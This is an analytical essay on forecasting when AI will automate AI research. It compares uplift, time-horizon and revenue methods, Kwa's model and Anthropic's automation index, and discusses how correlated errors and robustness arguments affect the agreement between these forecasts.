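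Kokotajlo mentions another check that does not need the simulation. In *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, the Automated Coder arrives at the start of 2027. The group estimates that events have moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 28 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because of this result. However, he co-wrote the scenario, and the group's measure of speed includes its own estimates of uplift.

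### Where Kwa's model gets its inputs

Kwa's model overlaps with these forecasts because it is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. The table compares it with the three methods behind Kokotajlo's forecast.

| | Time horizon | Uplift | Revenue | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | METR's tests | Staff surveys, a trial and researchers' guesses | Revenue of the leading AI company | Guesses about uplift |
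| Measure of capability | Effective compute | Effective compute | Effective compute | Effective compute |
| Future growth of compute | AI Futures Project's series | Same series | Same series | Kwa's own series, which approximates the AI Futures Project's after 2030 |
| Automation curve | Logistic, with a ceiling above 100% | Same curve | Same curve | Logistic, never reaching 100% |
| Milestone | Automated Coder | Automated Coder | Automated Coder | 99% of AI research automated |
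| Who set the parameters | Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo | Kokotajlo | Kwa |

Kokotajlo's three methods differ only in their main evidence and in how they use the automation curve. The curve determines how much capability an Automated Coder needs in the uplift method, but in the other two it affects only how much AI speeds up research before an Automated Coder exists.

Kwa's model differs from the AI Futures Model in its author, milestone and ceiling, but its date depends on the same measure of capability and a similar curve. Its starting share comes from the same kind of guess as in the uplift method. METR observes that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. This is useful to know about the larger model, but it does not make Kwa's model an independent forecast of when AI will automate research.

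### How correlated errors produce agreement

Suppose two methods estimate the same share, measured in logits, and the error of each has a standard deviation of s. Each error has a part that both methods share, c, and a part of its own, u₁ or u₂. The correlation r between the two errors is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. Then:

gap between the estimates = u₁ − u₂, with standard deviation s × √(2(1 − r))

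error of their average = c + (u₁ + u₂)/2, with standard deviation s × √((1 + r)/2)

The shared error disappears from the gap but remains in full in the average. With s at 0.5 logits, the results are:

| Correlation (r) | Standard deviation of the gap | Standard deviation of the average's error | Independent estimates the pair is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
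| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 1.01 |

At a correlation of 0.9, two estimates near 50% would be within about 11 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. But averaging them would barely narrow the 95% interval, from 27–73% for either estimate alone to 28–72%. Adding more methods with the same correlation would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only reduce the error to s × √r, or 0.47.

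If the errors are normally distributed and someone knows s and r, the size of the gap gives no information about the average's error. The average is as likely to be accurate when the two estimates differ by ten percentage points as when they differ by one. In practice nobody knows s, so a small gap is some evidence that the methods' own errors are small, but it gives no information about the error they share.

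Very close agreement between two estimates is also a reason to suspect that their errors are highly correlated. A gap of about 0.1 logits (2.5 percentage points near 50%) is nearly three times as likely if the correlation is 0.9 as if it is zero.

Correlation also changes the test for disagreement described earlier, which assumed independent errors. The correct version is:

z = (x₁ − x₂) / √(e₁² + e₂² − 2r × e₁ × e₂)

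In the comparison of Kwa's model with Anthropic's index, if one estimate was 50%, the other had to be below 24% or above 76% to differ significantly. With a correlation of 0.5 between the estimates, the limits would be about 31% and 69%. Ignoring a positive correlation therefore makes it too easy to conclude that two estimates are compatible.

### Five kinds of shared error

The clearest case is a method calibrated on the estimate it is supposed to check. Kwa set his starting share from guesses about uplift, so if researchers in a survey report an uplift of 1.6, that is hardly independent support for his 37.5%. The same problem would arise if an analyst chose the time saved at Anthropic's "collaborates" level to make the index match METR's survey. A method calibrated at one date can still be tested against later data. For example, a survey in 2027 could show that Kwa's curve rises too slowly.

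Estimates can also reuse the same numbers. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 for present coding uplift draws on METR's second trial, Anthropic's staff survey and a private estimate by Greenblatt. If another forecaster reads the same three sources and also arrives at 2, the sources still count only once. Suppose two people each give a weight of a to one common source and 1 − a to evidence of their own, and all of these have equally large, independent errors. The correlation between their estimates is:

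r = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

Giving half the weight to the common source produces a correlation of 0.5. Giving it three quarters produces 0.9.

When two estimates use the same task list, both can leave out the same work. Suppose a survey and a set of work records both use a list that covers 80% of researchers' hours, and both find that AI saves half of the time on it. If AI saves nothing on the remaining hours, the true share is 40%. The two methods agree on 50% in total and in every category, because neither has a category for the missing work. Sorting both sources with Epoch AI's list makes them easier to compare but creates this risk.

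Errors can also be shared when AI both does the work and rates it, as in Anthropic's index. Studies that measure different work can still share an AI judge's errors. Suppose AI models generally overestimate how long tasks take people by a factor of 1.5. Two studies that rely on these estimates would both find an uplift of 3 instead of 2, and would put the share at 67% instead of 50%. Using a judge from another company helps only if it makes different errors.

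Estimates can also agree because they are based on the same curve shape. Forecasters who fit logistic curves to similar guesses about the present will get similar dates for 99% automation, even if the true share levels off at 98%.

### The dispute over robustness

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what agreement between models proves. The biologist Richard Levins started the debate in 1966 by defending what is now called robustness analysis. Ecologists had no complete theory of the systems they studied, and every model they used was false in some respect, so Levins suggested looking for results that several different models shared. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Weisberg, 2005, *Robustness Analysis*).

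Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, put this in a much older tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on one object or result. He opened with a passage from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who wanted reasoning to resemble a cable of many slender fibres instead of a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The cable comparison suits separate pieces of evidence, but Kokotajlo's three dates depend on a shared assumption, so an error in it could affect all three.

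Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models is no substitute for observation. Weisberg sets out the three situations they distinguished. If every model in a set implies a result and at least one of the models is true, the result must be true. If all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, the shared result may be false. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes their complaint that the idea of robustness lacks a proper definition.

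Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that useful models are partly true and partly false. Let C be the core that all the models share, and V₁, V₂ and so on the parts that differ. If every combination of the core with one of these parts implies a result R, then:

C and (V₁ or V₂ or V₃ or …) → R

If the varying parts cover every plausible alternative, R follows from the core alone and does not depend on the simplifications that modellers varied. Modellers still need evidence that the core is true, and Levins agreed that this evidence has to come from observation.

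Weisberg illustrates the idea with models of predators and their prey. In the simplest one, the average number of predators divided by the average number of prey is:

ρ = r × b / m

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio of predators to prey falls. For example, if b is 0.1, lowering r from 1 to 0.8 and raising m from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces the number of predators per 100 prey from 20 to 11.

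Ecologists then limited how many prey the environment could support in the model. The endless oscillations of the original model disappeared, but the effect of the pesticide remained. The effect also remained when they limited how much each predator could eat. A general pesticide helps the prey if the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. Someone who wants to apply this result to a real lake would first need to check that the lake works this way.

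For the Automated Coder, the core includes effective compute as the measure of capability, the projected growth of compute, and the simulation, while the three trends vary. Their agreement suggests that if the core is right, the date does not depend much on which trend a forecaster uses. This makes an error specific to one threshold, such as the required time horizon, less worrying, but the agreement does not show that the core is right.

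Kwa's simplification of the AI Futures Model supports a broader conditional conclusion because it changes more assumptions. It drops the separate treatment of research taste and the dependence on time horizons, and it combines tasks and inputs differently. It still reaches 99% in the early 2030s, so those features probably don't produce the early date in the AI Futures Model. The logistic curve and the growth of compute are more likely causes, so they most need testing against data.

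The philosophical dispute has continued. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, notes that Bayesian accounts typically treat varied evidence as probabilistically independent, and that models with a common core are not independent in this sense. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts her earlier argument that robust models violate the independence condition some defenders of robustness had proposed. It also accepts that agreement between models is not enough to establish a result, but argues that robustness can still be useful.

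McLoone, Orzack and Sober recently objected that deriving a result from a model only establishes a logical truth, and that learning a logical truth should not change the probability of anything in the world. In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen replies that real modellers cannot foresee everything their assumptions imply. When they derive the same result without an assumption they had thought necessary, they have reason to believe that the remaining assumptions produce it.

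Lehtinen adds that modellers learn almost nothing by varying an assumption they already expected to be irrelevant. If nobody thought that Kokotajlo's date depended on the choice between uplift and revenue, finding that it doesn't should barely change anyone's confidence. But the agreement did surprise the AI Futures Project, which suggests that its members learned something.

Lehtinen also distinguishes agreement between models from agreement between experiments. An experimental result is itself evidence about the world, whereas deriving the same result from another model adds no observation. If a randomised trial and a time diary both show that AI saves 40% of researchers' hours, that is stronger evidence than two simulations agreeing, provided the trial and the diary do not share a serious error.

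### Setting parameters separately

Forecasters can reduce the risk of choosing parameters to match an expected answer by writing down every parameter, threshold and conversion rule before anyone runs the calculation, then publishing the first results unchanged. The AI Futures Project did this partly and informally. An outside organiser could hold the parameters until everyone had finished, which would have prevented Lifland's early look at the uplift results.

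Blinding works less well for simple models, because people can roughly work out the answer themselves. Someone who knows the present uplift, its doubling time and the uplift required for an Automated Coder can calculate the date in a few lines of arithmetic. A better procedure would have three people each estimate one of these parameters without seeing the other two values.

Having different people apply the same methods would be a stronger test. If three people each apply three methods, their nine dates can show whether the estimates depend more on the method or the person. Suppose one person's three dates are typically four months apart, while three people using the same method differ by two years. The close agreement among each person's dates would then mostly reflect that person's judgement. Everyone would have to record their first answers before discussing them, since deference to respected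 colleagues can make separate estimates converge.

Teams that read the same reports can still make the same mistakes, so they should also divide the data. METR lists several ways to find the present share and the steepness of the curve in Kwa's model, and these make some suitable pairs:

| Evidence used to set the model | Evidence that could test it | Error they might still share |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with staff about uplift | Randomised trial at another company | The work on which people are willing to go without AI |
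| Success of agents in coding transcripts | Time diaries from researchers not in the transcripts | Too little attention to work other than coding |
| Length of research tasks and AI's time horizon | Comparison of older and newer models on the same real tasks | Tasks that are too easy to specify |

The last column shows that estimates based on different data are not necessarily independent. A trial and a survey with no participants in common can both miss the same unpopular or confidential work.

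### Measuring how much two estimates share

Forecasters can estimate the correlation by varying the inputs that their methods have in common. They would change one shared input by its standard deviation, leave the others alone and record how far each answer moves. If the first answer moves by a₁ and the second by a₂, that input contributes the following to the correlation:

a₁ × a₂ / (s₁ × s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two answers' total errors. If the shared inputs are independent of one another and have roughly linear effects, their contributions can be added together.

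For an invented example, suppose two methods give dates for the Automated Coder, each with a total standard deviation of two years:

| Shared input | Movement of each date | Contribution to the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Future growth of compute | 1.0 year | 0.25 |
| Difficulty of the milestone | 1.2 years | 0.36 |
| Shape of the automation curve | 0.8 years | 0.16 |
| Total | | 0.77 |

If a third method had the same sensitivities, the average of the three dates would have a standard deviation of 1.84 years. If the errors were independent, it would be 1.15 years, so a forecaster who treated the methods as independent would be far too confident.

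This test can also show that two methods share less than they appear to. If slower growth in compute delays one date by a year and leaves the other unchanged, uncertainty about compute growth adds nothing to the correlation between the two methods' errors. If the dates move in opposite directions, the contribution is negative, and averaging the dates reduces error more than it would if the errors were independent.

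Changing a model's parameter values cannot reveal errors in assumptions that no parameter controls. The AI Futures Model, for example, assumes that effective compute is the right measure of capability, and no setting removes that assumption. Testing it would require a model without it, such as one in which the supply of suitable training data limits each kind of task separately. Halstead suggests tests of research taste as another indicator. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 is about as good as expert humans on P-Zero's verifiable tasks. Such tests would add new evidence, but a forecast that used their results in the same simulation would still share the simulation's other errors.

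### Trying both methods where the answer is known

The most direct way to test the methods is to apply them to cases where the correct share is known. There are no suitable past cases for Kwa's model, but researchers could create some by controlling which tasks people may give to AI.

For example, a company could time several teams on a fixed set of research tasks without AI. The teams would then do comparable tasks with AI allowed only on selected steps, such as plotting or writing evaluation code, and the company would measure the hours saved. It would vary the selected steps so that the true saving was 10% in some teams and 60% in others. People who did not know these figures would use surveys, transcripts and ratings of the work to estimate the share of hours saved.

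Comparing each estimate with the true share would directly show each method's error. If surveys were 15 percentage points too high in the same teams where transcripts were 12 points too high, the two methods would clearly share a source of error. Combining them would give much better evidence if their errors were unrelated, even if each method were less accurate on its own.

The number of teams limits how precisely researchers can measure this correlation. With 20 teams and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. That would rule out nearly perfect dependence, but it would be too wide to establish how much averaging the two methods improves on either one. Teams from several companies would be better than 20 from one, since colleagues may use the same tools and misjudge their savings in the same way.

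Researchers can test a top-down model's arithmetic more easily with simulated data. One group would invent a company, decide how hard each of its tasks is, and generate the survey answers, test scores and work records that the company would produce. Another group, without knowing how the data was built, would estimate the share of tasks that AI can automate now and forecast that share over the next three years. Some invented companies should have a logistic automation curve and others a curve that levels off early. If two forecasting methods that assume the same curve agree as closely on companies that don't follow it as on companies that do, their agreement doesn't help show which curve is correct.

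## Forecasts built on the share of tasks automated

To forecast when AI will automate a given share of tasks, such as 99%, a forecaster divides the estimated distance from the current share by a rate of growth. Forecasters can measure that distance in percentage points, logits or doublings. Each unit assumes a different growth curve, so two forecasters can start from the same measurements and get dates years apart. Forecasting the pace of AI progress takes a further step, because researchers who work twice as fast do not usually make AI improve twice as fast.

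### The three-parameter uplift model

The AI Futures Project's simplest forecast, from August 2026, needs only three numbers. They are present coding uplift (U), the uplift at which AI would count as an Automated Coder (A), and the time in which "uplift minus one" doubles (D):

time to Automated Coder = D × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. Uplift would rise from 2 to 3 after five months, then to 5, 9 and 17 at five-month intervals. To reach 20, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

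| Doubling time | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |

The shortest doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the last survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. The doubling time is still right if employees always exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor, but it is too short if they have come to exaggerate more.

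The forecast date for an Automated Coder depends much more on present uplift than on the uplift required. Setting the required uplift at 32, the figure from the project's full model in the median case, delays Kokotajlo's date by less than four months. Starting from a present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, gives a date of April 2030, while starting from the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported gives September 2027.

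Since log(uplift − 1) equals the logit of the share, the share in this model follows a logistic curve over time. A doubling time of five months gives a slope of 1.7 logits a year, at the fast end of the range in Kwa's model for all AI research. A doubling time of eight months gives a slope of 1.0, well inside that range.

The project's full model differs from this line in two ways. Its automation curve has a ceiling above 100%, so uplift minus one doubles faster as AI approaches full automation of coding. Effective compute also grows at a varying rate, as AI speeds up research and as supplies of labour and chips change.

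### The time-horizon and revenue anchors

The AI Futures Project also "anchors" the Automated Coder, or sets its position, in two other ways. One is to extend the trend in time horizons to the length of task that an Automated Coder would have to manage.

For example, if the horizon is 16 hours in spring 2026 and the required horizon is 125 years of 2,000 working hours each, the horizon has to double about 14 times. At four months per doubling, it would reach the requirement at the end of 2030. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it would do so in late 2028. If a horizon of one working year is enough, seven doublings at a constant four months each would reach it in summer 2028. The project's forecasters concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

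Estimates of the present horizon are also becoming less certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the trend itself. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

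A constant gap between tests and real work would not delay the forecast much. The earlier comparison with OpenAI's results suggested that a real task is as hard as a test task six times as long. If so, AI needs another 2.6 doublings, or about ten months. But Naam says the gap is widening, which means the horizon for real work doubles more slowly. At eight months per doubling, the 14 doublings would take until 2035. His evidence for the slower trend covers a few months at one company, where researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so it is too limited to establish a long-term rate.

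The other anchor is the annualised revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters fit an exponential curve relating revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, and read the corresponding capability off the curve. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index now rises about 15 points a year. They expect revenue growth to slow and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year. If the first Automated Coder arrived at 30 times today's revenue, for example, it would be about 2.1 years away at fivefold growth and 1.7 years away at sevenfold growth.

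Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows why the choice of company matters. Combined revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total.

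Revenue also depends on things other than capability. A company that moved chips from research to serving customers could raise its revenue while slowing its research.

Each of the three forecasters sets his own weights for the anchors, and uplift gets the most weight. They think an Automated Coder's uplift is easier to specify than its time horizon or its developer's revenue, and they expect uplift minus one to grow more steadily with capability than the time horizon does. Time horizons have the advantage that METR can measure them. Revenue is a less direct sign of coding ability than uplift or time horizon.

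The model takes a weighted average of the anchors' probabilities. Suppose the uplift anchor has a weight of 50% and gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by some date, the time-horizon anchor has a weight of 30% and gives 40%, and the revenue anchor has a weight of 20% and gives 50%. The combined chance is 0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 50%, or 52%. If all three anchors gave the same distribution, the combined distribution would be identical to it, so agreement among the anchors doesn't narrow the model's forecast.

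All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government limited training or companies agreed to slow down, the milestone would come later, but the delay would not show that the model was wrong. The forecasters had previously left this assumption unclear, and some had made it while their published notes implied the opposite.

### Kwa's forecast for 2032

The summary of METR's note gives late 2032 as the median date in Kwa's model for 99% automation of AI research and engineering, but a later passage gives mid-2032. The model assumes that compute and human labour both grow much more slowly after 2029.

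In most of Kwa's simulations, research output is also 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. He concludes that present trends would produce extremely powerful AI even without full automation of coding or superhuman research taste, which drive the AI Futures Model's fastest scenarios.

The four-year gap between Kokotajlo's simple calculation and Kwa's forecast comes partly from their different milestones. An automated share of 99% corresponds to an uplift of 100. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, uplift would reach 100 in May 2029, a year after it reaches 20. Most of the rest of the gap comes from the slower growth in automation that Kwa assumes, which he applies to all AI research rather than just coding, and from his assumed slowdown in compute and labour.

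Companies' targets are closer to Kokotajlo's date. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. According to Pistillo and colleagues, leading AI companies expect that between 2027 and 2028, AI agents will develop their successors without any human involvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Targets are weaker evidence than forecasts because companies use them partly to attract staff and investors.

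### Extending Anthropic's index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index shows how much a forecast depends on the assumed curve. Claude led about 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. A straight line through these two figures rises 25 percentage points every six months and reaches 100% in early 2028.

A logistic curve through the same points gives a much earlier date:

1. The logit of 1% is −4.60 and the logit of 26% is −1.05, so the index rose by 3.55 logits in six months, or 0.59 a month.
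2. The logit of 99% is 4.60, which is 5.64 above the August value.
3. Dividing 5.64 by 0.59 gives about 9.5 months, so the curve reaches 99% by about mid-2027.

Other curves also pass through both points:

| Curve | November 2026 | February 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 39% | 51% | 100% in early 2028 |
| Logistic | 67% | 92% | 99% by about mid-2027 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 50% | 44% | 49% | Never above 50% |
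| Exponential | Above 100% | Above 100% | Impossible |

The two measurements give no reason to favour any of the first three curves. A straight line or an ordinary logistic curve has two adjustable parameters, so it passes exactly through any two points and leaves no error to judge the fit by. A third measurement would help, because the straight line and the ordinary logistic curve differ by about 40 percentage points by February 2027.

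The date from the logistic curve also depends on the first data point, which Anthropic gave only as less than 1%. If the true share was 0.5%, the curve is steeper and reaches 99% in April 2027, about a month and a half earlier. Chan and colleagues date the 1% to March instead of February, which would also make the forecast about a month and a half earlier.

Even with a third or fourth data point, the index would not be a forecast of full automation, because much of its rise probably came from work that was just below the "leads" threshold in February. The next improvement in AI may raise the index less if the remaining work is harder or if people keep certain decisions for themselves.

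People would also still have work to do at an index of 100%, because they supervise the tasks that Claude leads. If AI saves 80% of the time on those tasks, an index of 100% means an uplift of 5. Kokotajlo's Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20 on coding alone.

### From researchers' uplift to the pace of progress

Faster researchers still need compute for their experiments. Greenblatt represents this with a Cobb-Douglas rule:

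pace of progress = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, doubling the pace requires a labour uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Greenblatt's separate guess is that people would have to work about five times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.43 and so gives labour somewhat less influence.

Under the rule, Kwa's uplift of 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026 would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The uplift of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October would make it 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate of about 2 and its upper limit of 3. So either the staff figure is too high or labour affects progress less than the rule implies.

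AI agents also take compute that researchers could have used for experiments. If agents take a fifth of the compute, the uplift needed to double the pace rises from 3.5 to 4.2. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, partly because such estimates depend on that split.

The result also depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Greenblatt's rule sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. The table keeps his weights but varies σ in the CES formula:

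| σ | Uplift needed to double the pace | Highest pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | No limit |
| 1 (Greenblatt's rule) | 3.5 | No limit |
| 0.87 (AI Futures Model) | 3.7 | About 200 times |
| 0.67 | 4.6 | 4.9 times |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2.2 times |
| 0.33 | Impossible | 1.5 times |

If σ is about 0.9 or more, its exact value barely affects the first doubling. At 0.5, progress could never become much more than twice as fast without more compute.

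Researchers do not know which row is right. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosive acceleration if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve their methods for doing so.

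Pistillo and colleagues cite leading AI researchers who think a company that employed all the world's most brilliant people, but had a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than today's companies do. This is consistent with Greenblatt's rule, under which a company would need 43 times as much labour to make up for losing 99% of its compute.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

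Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on the pace of progress. In the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) explains that progress counts as doubled when one year brings what would take two without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. According to the policy, this differs from doubling researchers' productivity. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling productivity would make progress only 1.46 times as fast.

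Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than 2x, and in September the company still found no sustained doubling. thezvi recalls that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

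In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, Zinner reports, Anthropic said in a further filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not its observations of current models. The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

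The determination is therefore a forecast. Anthropic has a reason not to wait for measurements, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is over. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic does not name the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects, and it had forecasts for future models removed from METR's public assessment.

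METR's own estimate has weaknesses too. Infobae reports METR's warning that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. METR saw no sign of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

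### Whether the acceleration compounds

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion and had not seen the unredacted report. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

An invented example shows how compounding can produce such a date. Suppose progress is now at twice the baseline pace, and each further year's worth of baseline progress doubles the pace again. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after takes three, and the one after that takes one and a half. The total never exceeds 12 months, however many steps follow. If each year's worth raises the pace by only 20%, the total is still less than three years. So the outcome depends less on the size of the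 first gain than on whether later gains stay as large in percentage terms, and a single observed doubling gives almost no information about that.

Researchers describe this condition with the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means a larger AI workforce. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling of effort more than doubles software efficiency, and slows if r is below 1.

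Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At these values, and without other bottlenecks, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

Limited compute could reverse this result. If research effort combines labour and compute, and labour has Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, better software on a fixed stock of chips raises effort only through labour. This multiplies r by 0.55, giving a range of 0.66 to 1.05, mostly below the threshold for acceleration. Adding chips would also raise research effort, but software alone would then no longer be driving the acceleration.

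Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues also think productivity gains are still too small for this, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the necessary level.

Kwa's equations show how a high share of automation can coexist with weak feedback. In his model, growth in software efficiency automates more tasks, which frees labour for the remaining ones, but it also makes further discoveries harder. The feedback outweighs the growing difficulty only if:

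α × v × f > β

α is the returns to labour, v the steepness of the automation curve, f the share of tasks automated and β the rate at which progress gets harder. With the middle values of Kwa's ranges, the left side is 0.04 when 50% of tasks are automated and 0.07 when nearly all are, while β is 0.65. Even with the values most favourable to feedback, the left side reaches at most 0.23, while β is 0.3. In this model, therefore, software progress cannot keep accelerating through automation alone, and the share reaches 99% largely because compute keeps growing.

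Kwa's model may understate the feedback. It never reaches full automation, when research labour would no longer depend on people, and it does not separately account for AI becoming better than people at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Model includes both, which helps explain why progress in that model can be much faster after the Automated Coder.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and other economists use "weak-link" models, in which the slowest tasks hold back total output. These are CES models with a negative ρ, and Amdahl's law is their extreme case. As AI gets faster at the tasks it can do, those tasks take up a shrinking share of the total time, and further improvements in them stop mattering. Output growth then depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. If it takes over a tenth of the remaining work each year, the speed-up grows by 11% a year. For the speed-up to double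 every year, AI has to take over half of the remaining work annually.

Human input already seems to be a bottleneck in AI research. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for it. If people answered instantly, the sessions would finish about five times as fast. This delay also gives companies a strong incentive to automate the remaining human steps, and Pistillo and colleagues expect that incentive to grow as fewer steps remain.

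Tasks that AI can never do would limit the acceleration but not prevent it. If 10% of researchers' work always needs a person, labour uplift cannot exceed a factor of 10 under Amdahl's law. By Greenblatt's rule, progress could then become at most 3.5 times as fast. If 20% needs a person, the limit is 2.4 times. Both limits are above the doubling that Anthropic expects, so ruling it out would take a larger share of such tasks.

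Training runs are a different kind of weak link, because more labour does not shorten them. Chan and colleagues put the longest at three months or more. If a new generation of models took nine months of research and three months of training, even instant research would make generations arrive only four times as fast. Companies can avoid part of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, and more efficient training reaches the same capability in less time. The AI Futures Project recently added retraining time to its simulation, which somewhat slowed the acceleration after the Automated Coder.

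Some weak links may also disappear before they begin to matter. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the hard tasks. They add that researchers lack data on which tasks will remain hard and how much those tasks would hold up the rest. This is the same uncertainty that surrounds the top of the automation curve.

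### Expert surveys

Surveys of experts give much later dates, though for a more demanding milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, compared with 2060 in the group's 2022 survey.

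These dates do not directly contradict a forecast of automated coding in 2028. Coding is one occupation, with plentiful data and quick tests, and an AI company could automate it while lawyers or managers still outperformed AI at their own work. The disagreement is about what happens next. The AI Futures Project expects automated coding to speed up progress towards every other skill, so a two-decade gap between the milestones would require strong bottlenecks of the kind weak-link models describe.

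The researchers answered about three years before METR published its evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, and the 13-year shift between the two surveys shows how quickly such forecasts can change. AI has also often passed benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected. But most of those benchmarks test well-specified tasks, so passing them early is only limited evidence that AI will soon master work that no benchmark covers.
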